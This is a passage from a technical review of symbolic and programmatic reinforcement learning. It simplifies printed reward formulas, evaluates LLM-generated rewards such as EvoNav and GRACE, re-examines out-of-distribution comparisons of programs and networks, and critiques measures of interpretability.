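In PixelCopter, the player steers a helicopter through a cave by turning its thrust on and off. The formula that Sheikh and colleagues print has eight inputs. With names in place of their numbers, and the operators written out according to the definitions in their appendix, it is:

```
a = smaller of tan(cos(block_distance)) and cos(ceiling_distance)
b = -|action - a|
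c = largest of 1, floor_distance, action and four other terms
d = c/10 if position is negative, otherwise action squared
e = 1 if d equals b exactly, otherwise 0
reward = smaller of action/10 and e
```

Most of this cancels out:

- **b** is minus an absolute value, so it is never above 0.
- **c** is at least 1, so c/10 is at least 0.1. A square is never negative either, so **d** is never below 0.
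- **d** and **b** can be equal only if both are 0, and d is 0 only when the action is 0. Therefore **e** can be 1 only when the action is 0.
- If e is 1, the reward is the smaller of 0 and 1, which is 0. If e is 0, the reward is the smaller of action/10 and 0.

The whole formula is therefore equivalent to:

```
reward = (smaller of action and 0) / 10
```

The helicopter's height, the ceiling, the floor and the blocks have no effect on the reward. Sheikh and colleagues do not state the codes for the actions. If an action's code is negative, the formula penalises that action everywhere. If the codes are 0 and 1, which is common for two actions, the reward is always zero.

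The paper says the formula appears to rely on trigonometric transformations of positional variables, but those terms never affect the result. It also concedes, fairly, that "we cannot claim that the particular reward function is interpretable." The formula is hard to understand at first, but anyone with the operator definitions can simplify it by hand, which would be infeasible with the Curiosity network.

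The simplification also casts doubt on the method's success in PixelCopter. A learner can't learn from a reward that is always zero, so if its policy did well, that was due to selection or luck. But this formula is only one example from the end of training, and it may not be the one that trained the champion. Sheikh and colleagues could settle this by simplifying the formulas of their best policies in the same way.

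### Reward code from language models

Language models can write rewards as ordinary Python, with variable names and comments. The best-known early method is Eureka, from 2023. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes how it works. Eureka gives a language model such as GPT-4 the environment's source code and prompts it for a batch of reward functions. It trains an agent on each one, then gives the model data on how each part of the reward changed during training. The model uses this to write an improved batch. On most tasks, the rewards it produced beat those written by human experts.

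Eureka still needs a person to define a measure of success for comparing the trained agents. REvolve uses people's judgements of the agents' behaviour instead. Cardenoso and Caarls have language models derive the measure from a written description of the system and the goal. They report better policies than Eureka's, but the average reward function their method generates fails, so it takes several runs to find a good one. If the model gets the goal wrong when it writes the measure, the search will favour reward functions with the same error.

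Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, criticise Eureka's rewards for lacking interpretability and compositional structure. Their method first evolves small programs that each detect a named event, such as a ball rolling over an obstacle. A language model then combines these detectors into a reward for a goal stated in words, and a conventional optimiser searches for actions that maximise that reward. Such a reward should be easier to read than arithmetic on coordinates, provided each detector correctly identifies the event it is named after.

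Cost is a bigger problem for rewards than for policies. A program that controls an agent only has to run for a few episodes, but to test a reward properly, researchers have to train an agent on it. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, reduce this cost by starting with much cheaper tests. Their robot has to cross a space 12 metres square among up to 20 moving people. The search carries eight rewards through three stages:

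1. **Recorded runs.** For ten generations, a language model edits the rewards without any training. Each reward scores ten recorded runs in each of 100 scenarios. EvoNav checks how closely the resulting ranking matches a simple rule that considers success, then progress, then collisions.
2. **Short training.** For 16 rounds, each reward trains a small policy for 8,000 steps, and the model revises the code in response to the results.
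3. **Full training.** For three rounds, each reward trains a full policy for ten million steps, again with revisions.

This comes to 24 full training runs, instead of the 232 needed to train on every reward in every round. Zhao and colleagues put the cost at $4.81, compared with $18.02 for CARD, an earlier method. They used gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025.

The table shows the results when the people could change direction partway through. All four robots had the same network architecture and training method, so only the reward differed. CrowdNav++ is an earlier system with a hand-written reward.

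| Reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Time spent where people were about to walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ | 89.4% | 7.9% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 7.3% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

EvoNav's robot collided less often than the one with the hand-written reward, but it spent almost twice as much time in people's predicted paths. When people didn't change direction, the figure rose from 3.1% to 8.9%. Yet Zhao and colleagues say the evolved rewards penalise the robot more heavily the closer it gets to a person. Someone reading that in the code would probably expect the robot to stay out of people's way, but the code doesn't show how a trained robot will balance this penalty against reaching the goal.

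Full training, the most compute-intensive stage, added little to the success rate, which was already 92.9% after the short training. It reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%, but timeouts rose from 1.4% to 2.3%.

### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Some tasks have no measure of success, only recordings of someone doing them well. Inverse reinforcement learning uses these recordings to infer a reward function that would explain the behavior. Most modern versions represent the reward function as a neural network, but GRACE, a method by Sapora and colleagues, writes it as Python code.

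GRACE shows a language model some expert runs and some random ones, and asks for reward functions that give high values to the expert's states and low values to the others. To measure how well a reward does this, it converts the reward into an estimate of how likely it is that a state came from the expert:

```
D = exp(reward) / (exp(reward) + probability of the action under the policy)
```

If the policy gives the action a probability of 0.5, a reward of 3 makes D about 0.98 and a reward of −3 makes it about 0.09. The fitness is the average of log D over the expert's states plus the average of log(1 − D) over the non-expert states. To produce each new version, GRACE gives the model an existing reward's code, some states that the code scored wrongly, and those scores. GRACE keeps the 20 best rewards and repeats this for up to 100 generations. It can also train an agent on the best reward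 and add the agent's runs to the non-expert examples, which exposes mistakes that random runs would not.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight expert runs per task, the rewards separated expert from non-expert states perfectly on every task, including in runs that GRACE had not used. They then trained agents on these rewards, on the tasks' true rewards, and with GAIL, a neural method that had 2,000 expert runs per task. These are some of the success rates:

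| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door in a stated location | 39% | 100% | 40% |
| Go to a door | 74% | 99% | 37% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Put an object between two others | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Swap two balls between rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents trained on GRACE's rewards beat those trained on the true reward on the first two tasks, most likely because the true reward is sparse and GRACE's rewards give partial credit. On the matching-door task, GRACE's reward classified the recorded states perfectly, but the agent succeeded less than half as often as one trained on the true reward. In BabyAI, only the last state of each expert run counted as an expert state, so a perfect score shows only that the reward can recognise a finished task among the recorded states. The reward may still fail to guide an agent to that point or to give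 sensible values to unrecorded states. The failures on the last two tasks may have little to do with GRACE's rewards, since agents trained on the true rewards did no better.

When GPT-4o wrote the reward code, agents trained on GRACE's rewards in four simulated robot tasks earned 77% to 97% of the return that agents earned with the true reward. Each reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

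### Learned shaping on a real robot

In *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm learns from both demonstrations and potential-based shaping. The method, FLORA, keeps a sparse reward for success and learns a program that computes the potential, an estimate of how far the task has progressed. FLORA works with five demonstrations per task.

The potential can't use camera images directly, for the same reason that policy formulas can't. FLORA therefore uses neural networks to find the gripper and the objects and to track points on them in three dimensions. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, writes the program, and Bayesian optimisation tunes its constants. A program scores well if its potential rises steadily during the demonstrations, its bonuses are rarely negative, and it identifies the stage of the task correctly. This search takes one to eight hours and doesn't use the robot.

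These are the successes out of 20 attempts after training on the real arm. ReWiND, the strongest rival method in simulation, uses a neural reward.

| Task | Training time | Sparse reward only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box | 20 minutes | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Insert a peg | 20 minutes | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb | 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Xu and colleagues then reused the box reward, unchanged, to train the arm with the box in new positions, from a different camera angle and with two new boxes. In each case, the arm succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts with FLORA and in 0 to 10 with ReWiND. In simulation, FLORA's success rate was 96% on four simple tasks and 42% on four difficult ones, nearly double that of the best competing method.

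They credit much of this to the symbolic form, and call it necessary for reliable generalisation. To test this, they replaced the program with a transformer that used the same tracked points. In the original setting, the program's ranking of successful, partly successful and random runs had a correlation of 0.80 with the correct order, compared with 0.60 for the transformer. When the objects moved to new positions, these correlations fell to 0.57 and 0.52, and the transformer followed the progress of successful runs more closely than the program did (0.96 against 0.85). The program helps to recognise failures, but these figures don't show that it is necessary for generalisation.

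Xu and colleagues also say that potential-based shaping eliminates reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in ways its designers didn't intend. But shaping can only prevent hacking of the bonuses. A classifier supplies the real robot's success signal, and if the robot finds a way to fool the classifier, shaping doesn't reduce its incentive to do so.

FLORA's milestones add another complication. Under plain shaping, a robot that lifts an object and then drops it loses the bonus for lifting it, which Xu and colleagues found made training unstable. For each milestone, they therefore add a bonus that the robot doesn't lose immediately when it drops the object. The proof can still hold, because each later step deducts a small amount, 1 − γ times the bonus, and these deductions eventually cancel the bonus. But the proof assumes that the steps go on forever. If an episode stops early,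 the robot keeps part of the bonus, and the best policy could change.

Even when the best policy stays the same, shaping can make it harder to find. Xu and colleagues give the example of a peg that jams in the hole. The robot has to pull the peg back, which lowers the potential, so it loses points. It regains them when the peg advances again, but it can learn this only after losing them.

### What reading a reward can reveal

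Neural agents trained on the same reward can turn out differently because they are not perfect learners. In the GRACE experiments, agents trained on the true reward for Walker, a two-legged robot, had an average return of 2,675 with a standard deviation of 292 over five runs. Someone who understood the reward and the rules of the environment could largely work out what a perfect learner would do, but to know what a particular neural agent learned, they would have to test it or analyse its policy.

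A readable reward is much more useful before training, because a person can look for loopholes in it. Zhao and colleagues print the reward that EvoNav's search started from. It pays 10 points for reaching the goal and −20 for a collision, both of which end the episode. At other steps, it is meant to reward progress:

```
last_step = distance between the robot's last two positions
travelled = distance from the start to the previous position
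reward    = 2 * (travelled - last_step)
```

These lines don't refer to the goal. A robot that stops 5 metres from its starting point, in any direction, gets 10 points at every step. It would earn far more by standing there than by reaching the goal. The code also takes the robot's radius from the last number in its position, which is its y-coordinate. At y = 6, the code therefore counts the robot as having reached the goal anywhere within 6 metres of it. A reader can find both faults in the printed code without training the robot. The language model revised this reward many times, so the final version may not contain these faults.

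Sapora and colleagues describe similar mistakes in GRACE's rewards. When the agent had to open two doors in a given order, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order. When the agent had to swap two balls between rooms, GRACE sometimes rewarded it for picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. Once people know about such a mistake, they can correct it by including a run with that mistake among the non-expert examples.

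Code that looks surprising may still be correct. GRACE's reward for setting a timer on a phone gives a small amount for opening the right tab, more for each correct digit, and 100 points once all the digits are right, even if the timer isn't running. This is a loophole if the user wanted the timer to start, but correct if the user only wanted it set. Someone reading the code can notice this and ask which the user wanted.

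Comments can mislead readers of rewards, just as they can in policies. GRACE's reward for Hopper, the one-legged robot, contains this line (with x for the first input):

```
reward += 2 * min(0, x)    # bonus for negative x
```

When x is −1, this "bonus" is −2. Two later lines subtract 2x when x is positive and another 0.5 × |x| when it is negative. In total, the code penalises negative values slightly more than positive ones, even though, according to its comments, the expert's values are typically negative. The reward also adds 3 points per unit of the sixth input when that input is positive. In the usual version of this task, the sixth input is the robot's forward speed, which probably explains why agents trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

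## Testing performance on seen and unseen tasks

Neural policies often score as well as symbolic ones, or better, on the tasks they were trained on. Researchers have made a stronger performance claim for programs on out-of-distribution tests, in which a policy faces a track with sharper bends, a larger grid or a tighter parking space than it met in training. Verma and colleagues made this claim for racing cars in 2018, Inala and colleagues for parking, and Trivedi and colleagues for the robot Karel. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues re-examined all three and traced much of the programs' advantage to how earlier researchers had trained the networks.

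### What a fair comparison holds equal

A difference in return reveals something about programs and networks only if little else differs between them. At least five things should match:

- Observations. If a program reads five yes-or-no perceptions and a network reads the whole map, the network has many more inputs that may match the right action by coincidence.
- Reward. Both policies should train on the same one, although a network may exploit it more fully.
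- Training budget. This includes the runs that researchers spend on choosing settings.
- Seeds. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random choices, and runs with different seeds can end in very different policies. Researchers should also count failed runs in the same way for both.
- Human effort. Someone who builds a PID controller into the language, or supplies a working program to start from, has solved part of the task.

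The last item is the hardest to measure, and papers rarely say how long the language took to design. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* points out that the racing and parking experiments each used a language made for one task. It uses a single language for its own benchmark of 14 games, which range from mowing a lawn to football. That makes it harder to build the solution to one game into the grammar, though people still chose building blocks that suit this kind of game, such as measuring the distance to the nearest object in a given direction.

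### Racing on unseen tracks

In the 2018 experiment, each program and network trained on one of two tracks and then drove two others of similar difficulty. The networks crashed on all four unseen tracks, after 1,608 to 3,232 metres, and the programs finished all four. The programs also performed better with faulty sensors. When the engine-speed and track-position readings, which the program depends on, each went blank about half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier training track before crashing, and the network drove 21 metres.

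But the programs drove more slowly. On G-Track-1, the easier training track, the program's lap took 61.6 seconds and the network's took 54.3. On Aalborg, the harder one, the times were 158.9 and 109.7 seconds, or about 59 and 85 km/h. At those speeds, the network's car needs roughly twice as much grip as the program's in the same bend. A policy that takes every bend of its training track near the limit has almost no grip to spare for a sharper bend on a new track. The programs may therefore have transferred to new tracks because they drove slowly.

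Rajabpour and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network's reward, which they write in a form equivalent to:

```
reward = speed * (β*cos(angle) - |sin(angle)| - |offset|)
```

The angle is between the car's heading and the direction of the track, and the offset is the car's distance from the centre line, scaled so that the edge of the track is at 1. The original reward has β = 1 and the cautious one β = 0.5. Suppose the angle is 0.2 radians (11 degrees) and the offset is 0.4. The bracket is then 0.38 under the original reward, so driving faster increases the reward, and −0.11 under the cautious one, so driving faster reduces it. Driving faster still increases the cautious reward when the car is on the centre line and pointing along the track.

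These are the lap times in minutes and seconds. The last column counts only networks that had learned to finish their training track.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | – |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 | 76% |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 | 69% |
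| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | – |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 | 100% |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 | 100% |

Networks can evidently generalise to these tracks even with all 29 sensors, so this result did not depend on using fewer inputs. The percentages are less impressive given the number of training runs. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to finish G-Track-1, and 4 of 15 learned to finish Aalborg. Of the 30 runs on G-Track-1, 10 produced a network that could finish G-Track-2 and 9 produced one that could finish E-Road.

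All three runs behind the programs' results transferred, but this doesn't mean that the program search is more reliable than training a network, because the search starts by training a network for the program to imitate. When Verma and colleagues repeated the search in 2019 with 25 seeds per track, its crash rate equalled the network's on all five tracks and reached 92% on the hardest.

Cautious driving explains the results on Aalborg better than those on G-Track-1. The four cautious networks trained on Aalborg were faster than the program, and all of them still transferred. Those trained on G-Track-1 were about a quarter slower than the program, yet three of the 13 failed on G-Track-2 and four on E-Road. If a low average speed were enough for transfer, they should have done at least as well as the program. Braking before the bends may matter more than average speed, but lap times don't show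 where a car slows down.

A more direct test would make the programs drive faster and check whether they start to crash. Rajabpour and colleagues expect they would, but did not run this test. The 2019 experiments come close to it, because PROPEL, the method that trains its teacher as a correction to the current program, produced both programs and faster decision trees. Verma and colleagues trained each kind of policy on each of five tracks and tested it on the other four, which gives 20 pairs of training and test tracks. A pair counts as finished if at least half of the 25 seeds completed a lap.

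| Policy | Median laps on the three easier tracks (seconds) | Finished, all 20 pairs | Finished, 12 pairs from the three easier tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROPEL programs | 94, 119, 147 | 10 | 5 |
| PROPEL trees | 78, 79, 110 | 5 | 3 |
| Networks | 79, 90, 101 | 2 | 2 |

The count over all 20 pairs understates how well the networks transfer. On the two hardest tracks, most of them never learned to finish a lap, so they had nothing to transfer. Among the other 12 pairs, the trees drove about as fast as the networks and finished only one more pair, while the slower programs finished five. This fits the caution explanation, though the numbers are small.

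Much of PROPEL's reliability on the two hardest tracks came from its first program, a hand-written controller that already finished all five tracks without a crash, in laps of 244 to 403 seconds. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from a trained network instead, its programs crashed as often as the networks on those two tracks.

### Larger grids for Karel

LEAPS, which searches a learned space of Karel programs, was trained on grids 8 or 12 squares wide. On 100-by-100 grids, its programs for the staircase and maze tasks kept their perfect scores of 1.00, while no other method scored above 0.10.

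Two of the networks' failures are weak evidence about generalisation. One network took the whole grid as its input, so it could not accept a larger grid. Trivedi and colleagues retrained it from scratch on the large grids, and its score of 0 shows that it failed to learn there. The other was a recurrent network, which has a built-in memory, and it received the same perceptions as the programs. It scored only 0.13 on the small staircase, so it had learned little that could transfer to a larger one. Its drop from 1.00 to 0.04 in the maze, however, is a real failure to generalise.

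Rajabpour and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a plain one and added the robot's last action to its inputs. The last action matters because the surroundings can look identical whether the robot is going up the stairs or down. It also makes a loop unnecessary, since the rule "if you have just turned right, move; otherwise turn right" reproduces the loop that climbs the stairs in LEAPS's program.

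| Task | LEAPS, small | LEAPS, 100 × 100 | Plain network, small | Plain network, 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Find the way through a maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add to existing markers | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvest every square | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

The plain network matched or beat LEAPS on every task, although both essentially failed to harvest the large grid. A network that perceives only its immediate surroundings can learn a strategy such as following the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also links having fewer distinguishable situations to transfer across task sizes. It adds that some transfer is impossible for any algorithm, since an agent that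 has learned long division may have nothing to reuse in navigation.

This comparison also has faults. Rajabpour and colleagues list settings for tuning the network that make 216 combinations, with three runs for each. They rightly chose the best combination by its return in training, but they took the LEAPS scores from the original paper without any new tuning. They also did not test programs found by plain hill climbing, which solves all five tasks on small grids. The results therefore refute the claim that networks can't generalise here, but they don't show that networks generalise better than the best programs.

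### Parking in a tighter space

The gap between the two parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units long in training and 11 to 12 in the test. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines with Inala and colleagues' method. They also trained 15 neural networks, and ran each policy from 100 starting positions.

| | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter gaps | 16% | 18% |
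| Perfect on all 100 training starts | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Perfect on all 100 test starts | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

Neither the state machines nor the networks are reliable. The state machines' success rate fell by 10 points and the networks' by 68, but a small drop doesn't show that a policy works well, because a policy that always fails would have no drop. On the tighter gaps, the average success rates are almost equal.

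The perfect policies are a better argument for programs, because in practice people would train several policies and keep one that did well in training. Two state machines solved every training start, and two, apparently the same ones, solved every test start. Six networks also solved every training start, but none of them solved every test start. Two successes are very little evidence, though. If networks had the same one-in-15 chance as the state machines of solving every test start, 15 runs would still produce no perfect network about 36% of the time.

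The 2026 version of the work, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, concludes more generally that a form of policy generalises if it can express a policy that works on the new tasks and the search can find that policy. On this account, the earlier networks could already express good policies, and the cautious reward and added input helped training find them. That seems right for racing and Karel. But Rajabpour and colleagues made these changes after the earlier papers had shown which tests the networks failed. Someone training a network for a new task would have to guess which changes it needs, whereas a small language imposes some of them from the start.

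### Breadth-first search in a sparse maze

Rajabpour and colleagues also looked for a task on which programs should have an advantage. In the usual Karel maze, the corridors are one square wide, so the robot always has a wall to follow. In their sparse maze, the corridors are wider, and the robot needs to remember where it has been. Programs can store this in a queue or a stack, data structures that networks have trouble learning to imitate.

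They used FunSearch with a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5-Coder, a language model from 2024. After 21 iterations it produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that works like this:

1. Put the starting square in a queue.
2. Take the first square from the queue. If it is the goal, stop and return the route to it.
3. Otherwise, add its open neighbours that are not yet on the list of visited squares to the end of the queue, each with the route that leads there.
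4. Go back to step 2.

Nearer squares come out of the queue before more distant ones, so the first route the program finds to the goal is a shortest one. The program scored 1.00 on both 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 grids. A recurrent network scored 0.09 and 0.11, averaged over 30 seeds.

FunSearch's result comes from a single run, and its program and the network did not have the same information. Squares next to each other in the algorithm's queue can be far apart in the maze, so a robot that sees only its surroundings would have to walk back and forth between them. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm assumes the agent can "jump around". The program they print avoids the walking by reading the complete map of walls and the goal's position, then planning the whole route before the first move. The network apparently received information only about the neighbouring squares. This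 difference breaks the rule about equal observations that their paper applied to earlier work.

The experiment shows that a language model can write a Python algorithm that works at any size, which is unsurprising because the algorithm appears in so many textbooks. To show that programs have an advantage, researchers would have to give the network the map too, or make the program explore with local perceptions. There is some reason to expect the network to struggle even then. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to find shortest paths. The models did well on unseen maps but consistently failed when the paths were longer than those in training.

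### Linear policies that walk

Very simple policies can also do surprisingly well on tasks that look hard. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear policies for the simulated robots of the MuJoCo suite. Each motor command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings, with no hidden layers or memory. Training starts with every weight at zero, tries random changes in both directions, compares the returns, and shifts the weights towards the changes that did better.

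On Humanoid, a two-legged, human-shaped robot, the best linear policies had average returns above 11,500, the highest in the literature at the time. After two million steps on Hopper, they averaged 3,306, compared with about 3,000 for the neural method SAC. They did worse on other tasks, such as HalfCheetah, where they reached 5,024 after ten million steps and SAC reached about 11,500.

These scores are averages over three seeds, which was common practice. When Mania and colleagues used 100 seeds, training succeeded about 70% of the time on most of the robots but only 20% of the time on Walker2d. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. Researchers using only three seeds could easily have missed this variation.

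The linear policies also had a different training reward. Humanoid normally gives 5 points for every step without a fall, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000 points, and random search kept finding policies that stood still. Mania and colleagues removed this bonus in training and restored it for the final scores. Videau's evolved formulas for Hopper also got stuck standing still. A linear policy can make Hopper move, so the formula language probably wasn't the cause.

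The linear policy for Humanoid is not a readable solution to walking. Humanoid has 376 sensor readings and 17 motors, so the policy has 6,392 weights, and nobody can tell from them how it walks. The experiment also didn't test the policies on a different robot or on rough ground. Recht, one of the three researchers who ran it, suggested in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that success on these tasks has more to do with exploiting the simulator's approximations than with learning a reasonable way to walk. It is useful to include a linear policy when comparing symbolic and neural policies, because if it also solves the task, a good score is little evidence in favour of either form.

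### Small trees that are optimal in mazes

For one family of tasks, a shallow decision tree can provably be as good as any policy. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) considers an agent that moves one step at a time along the axes of a d-dimensional space with k box-shaped obstacles. It proves that some oblique tree, with depth at most proportional to log k + 2^d, reaches the goal in the fewest possible steps from every start.

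In two dimensions, the construction is easy to follow:

1. Extend every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and draw a vertical and a horizontal line through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles.
2. Compute the shortest distance to the goal from every point where two lines cross.
3. To choose an action, find the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of vertical lines and then the list of horizontal ones.
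4. For each of the rectangle's four corners, add the distance from the agent to the corner and the distance from the corner to the goal. Move towards the corner with the smallest total.

No obstacle can lie partly inside a rectangle, so the agent can walk straight to any corner of a free rectangle. The proof mainly shows that a route through the corners is never longer than the best route.

With ten obstacles, there are up to 21 vertical lines and 22 columns. Five yes-or-no tests find the column, five more find the row, and three comparisons choose the corner, so a decision takes about 13 tests. The whole tree is much bigger, because there are up to 484 rectangles and each needs its own comparison of corners. Mansour and colleagues measure interpretability by depth alone. Lipton distinguished between being able to follow one decision and being able to take in the whole policy, and depth covers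 only the first.

The theorem also does not cover learning. The construction needs a complete map, and the tree fits only that maze, so moving one obstacle may require a new tree. Moves are deterministic, except in an extension where they all fail with the same fixed probability. The 2^d term also grows quickly, since a box in ten dimensions has 1,024 corners. In the 2026 re-examination's terms, the theorem guarantees that the language contains an optimal policy, but not that a search guided by rewards would find it.

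## Measuring whether people can read the result

Mansour and colleagues call their maze trees interpretable because the trees are shallow. Depth is easy to measure because nobody has to read the policy. Other measures take more effort but come closer to testing whether a real reader understands it. The one that takes the most effort is to give people a policy and see what they can do with it. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, point out that researchers commonly skip measurement, print a few programs and claim that they are interpretable.

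### Counting nodes

The cheapest measures count a policy's parts, such as the symbols in a formula or the tests in a tree. Ringer and Tokic count leaves, because that number stays the same however someone formats the code. They then try to reduce it. Starting from distilled trees with up to 1,024 leaves, their best pruning method works like this:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
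2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes, and merge any test whose two branches lead to the same action.
3. Run the smaller tree. If the return has dropped too far, restore the batch and try half of it.
4. Continue until nothing more can go.

On LunarLander with continuous engine power, the full tree of 1,024 leaves had an average return of 237. The return fell to 155 at 120 leaves but was 206 at 32 leaves. The standard deviations are between 90 and 150, so some of this variation is chance. On CartPole, pruning cut a tree from eight leaves to six without any loss.

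A tree with 32 leaves is presumably easier to read than one with 1,024. Smaller differences in size are harder to interpret, because a count includes parts that do nothing. The Mountain Car policy from BASIL has five rules and seven tests, but it behaves almost exactly like a single test. Silva and colleagues print a CartPole tree in which two tests lead to the same action whatever the result, and a LunarLander rule list in which the agent can never reach many of the rules.

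Counting parts also leaves out what they mean. "Vertical speed is at most −0.05" and "feature 13 is at most 0.81" each count as one test. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge this problem and add that people might find a larger tree more readable than a smaller one if its inputs are easier to understand. They leave user studies to future work.

### A formula fitted to people's answers

Hein and colleagues tried to improve on plain counting by giving each operator a weight, such as 1 for plus and 4 for tanh, but they chose the weights by judgement. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) estimated such weights from people's answers instead.

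They generated 1,000 random formulas and asked about them in an online survey, which they sent to university departments and posted on Reddit and Twitter. Each of the 334 respondents answered eight multiple-choice questions, giving 2,672 answers in all. Half the questions were about simulatability. One of these asked for the approximate value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28, which is −41. The other half asked how a formula behaves as one input varies, for instance whether it stays within bounds and always has a value.

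Respondents also said how confident they were. Virgolin and colleagues grouped formulas with the same structure and multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence. They then fitted this equation to the results, which predicts the product as a percentage:

```
score = 79.1 - 0.2*symbols - 0.5*operations
             - 3.4*non-arithmetic operations
             - 4.5*non-arithmetic operations nested in one another
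```

Symbols are inputs, constants and operations, and the non-arithmetic operations are roots, powers, sines and cosines. A plus sign therefore lowers the score by 0.7 points and a cosine lowers it by 4.1, or by 8.6 if it sits directly inside another non-arithmetic operation. The ratio of a plus sign to a cosine is about 1 to 6, fairly close to Hein and colleagues' guess of 1 to 4.

Applied to four formulas from earlier sections, the equation gives these scores:

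| Formula | Symbols | Score |
|---|---|---|
| angle + spin | 3 | 78.0 |
| −0.37 × height − vertical speed + 0.1 | 7 | 76.2 |
| distance reading / knee speed − hip angle + body angle | 7 | 76.2 |
| cos(cos(y)) | 3 | 66.2 |

The first and last formulas have the same number of symbols, but the equation rightly rates the nested cosines as harder. The middle two have the same score, although one is Videau's easily understood formula for a lander's main engine and the other comes from the walking-robot policy that even Videau found hard to interpret. The survey could not detect this difference because its inputs, x₁ and x₂, did not stand for anything.

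The equation is also imprecise. It explains about half of the variation in the survey results and has an average error of 26%, so a ten-point gap between two formulas is weak evidence that one is easier to read. Virgolin and colleagues fitted it to only 73 groups of formulas. They did not separate experts from beginners, or questions about a single value from questions about overall behaviour. Questions about overall behaviour are more relevant to policies because they require people to think about many inputs at once.

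Virgolin and colleagues then used the score as a second goal in evolving formulas for 13 prediction tasks, and compared them with formulas evolved to be short. The new formulas were often longer but contained fewer sines, logarithms and other non-arithmetic operations, and on most tasks they predicted better. The researchers call them "arguably more interpretable". They based this judgement on looking at the formulas themselves, though they could have tested it with the survey.

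### Running time and program size

Neither measure can compare a tree with a neural network, because a leaf and a weight are different things. Kohler and colleagues wanted to compare policies of any form without recruiting people, so they used a policy's running time as a proxy for how hard it is to follow one decision, and its size in bytes for how hard it is to read the whole policy.

Both numbers depend on the software as well as the policy. A neural network usually runs as a few array operations, which specialised libraries execute very fast, while a tree may run line by line. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy into plain Python, with each multiplication and comparison written out and run in sequence, as in the longer listing of the nine-number valley policy. They format all the programs the same way and time them on the same type of processor.

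They tested whether unfolding was necessary by measuring the policies' readability before and after it. Before unfolding, policies of the same kind scored as almost equally readable, even when one had many times more parameters than another. This contradicts earlier studies in which people found some sizes of tree easier to read than others. After unfolding, larger policies scored as harder to read.

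For the main experiment, they distilled trained networks from the Stable Baselines3 collection into 15 kinds of student: a linear policy, ordinary trees of five sizes, oblique trees of five sizes, and small networks of four sizes. Repeated runs produced about 40,000 policies, roughly 35,000 for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games.

Trees and networks change places depending on the measure. By running time, trees are easier to read than networks. By program size, a network can be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A calculation for LunarLander, which has eight inputs and four actions, shows how this happens:

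| | Balanced tree with 128 leaves | Network with two hidden layers of four units |
|---|---|---|
| Work for one decision | 7 comparisons | 64 multiplications, plus additions |
| To read all of it | 127 tests and 128 actions | 12 lines of arithmetic with 76 numbers |

For each decision, the tree uses only one of its paths while the network uses all of its weights, so both numbers are worth reporting.

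Kohler and colleagues say their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies. The running times agree with studies in which people found trees easier than equations, although those studies tested classifiers rather than policies. The program sizes disagree with those studies, but Kohler and colleagues count this as a success too, because Lipton had argued that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree. If either ranking counts as confirmation, comparing trees with networks is a weak test of the measures. The results before and after unfolding are better evidence, because the measure could have failed there, and did fail without unfolding.

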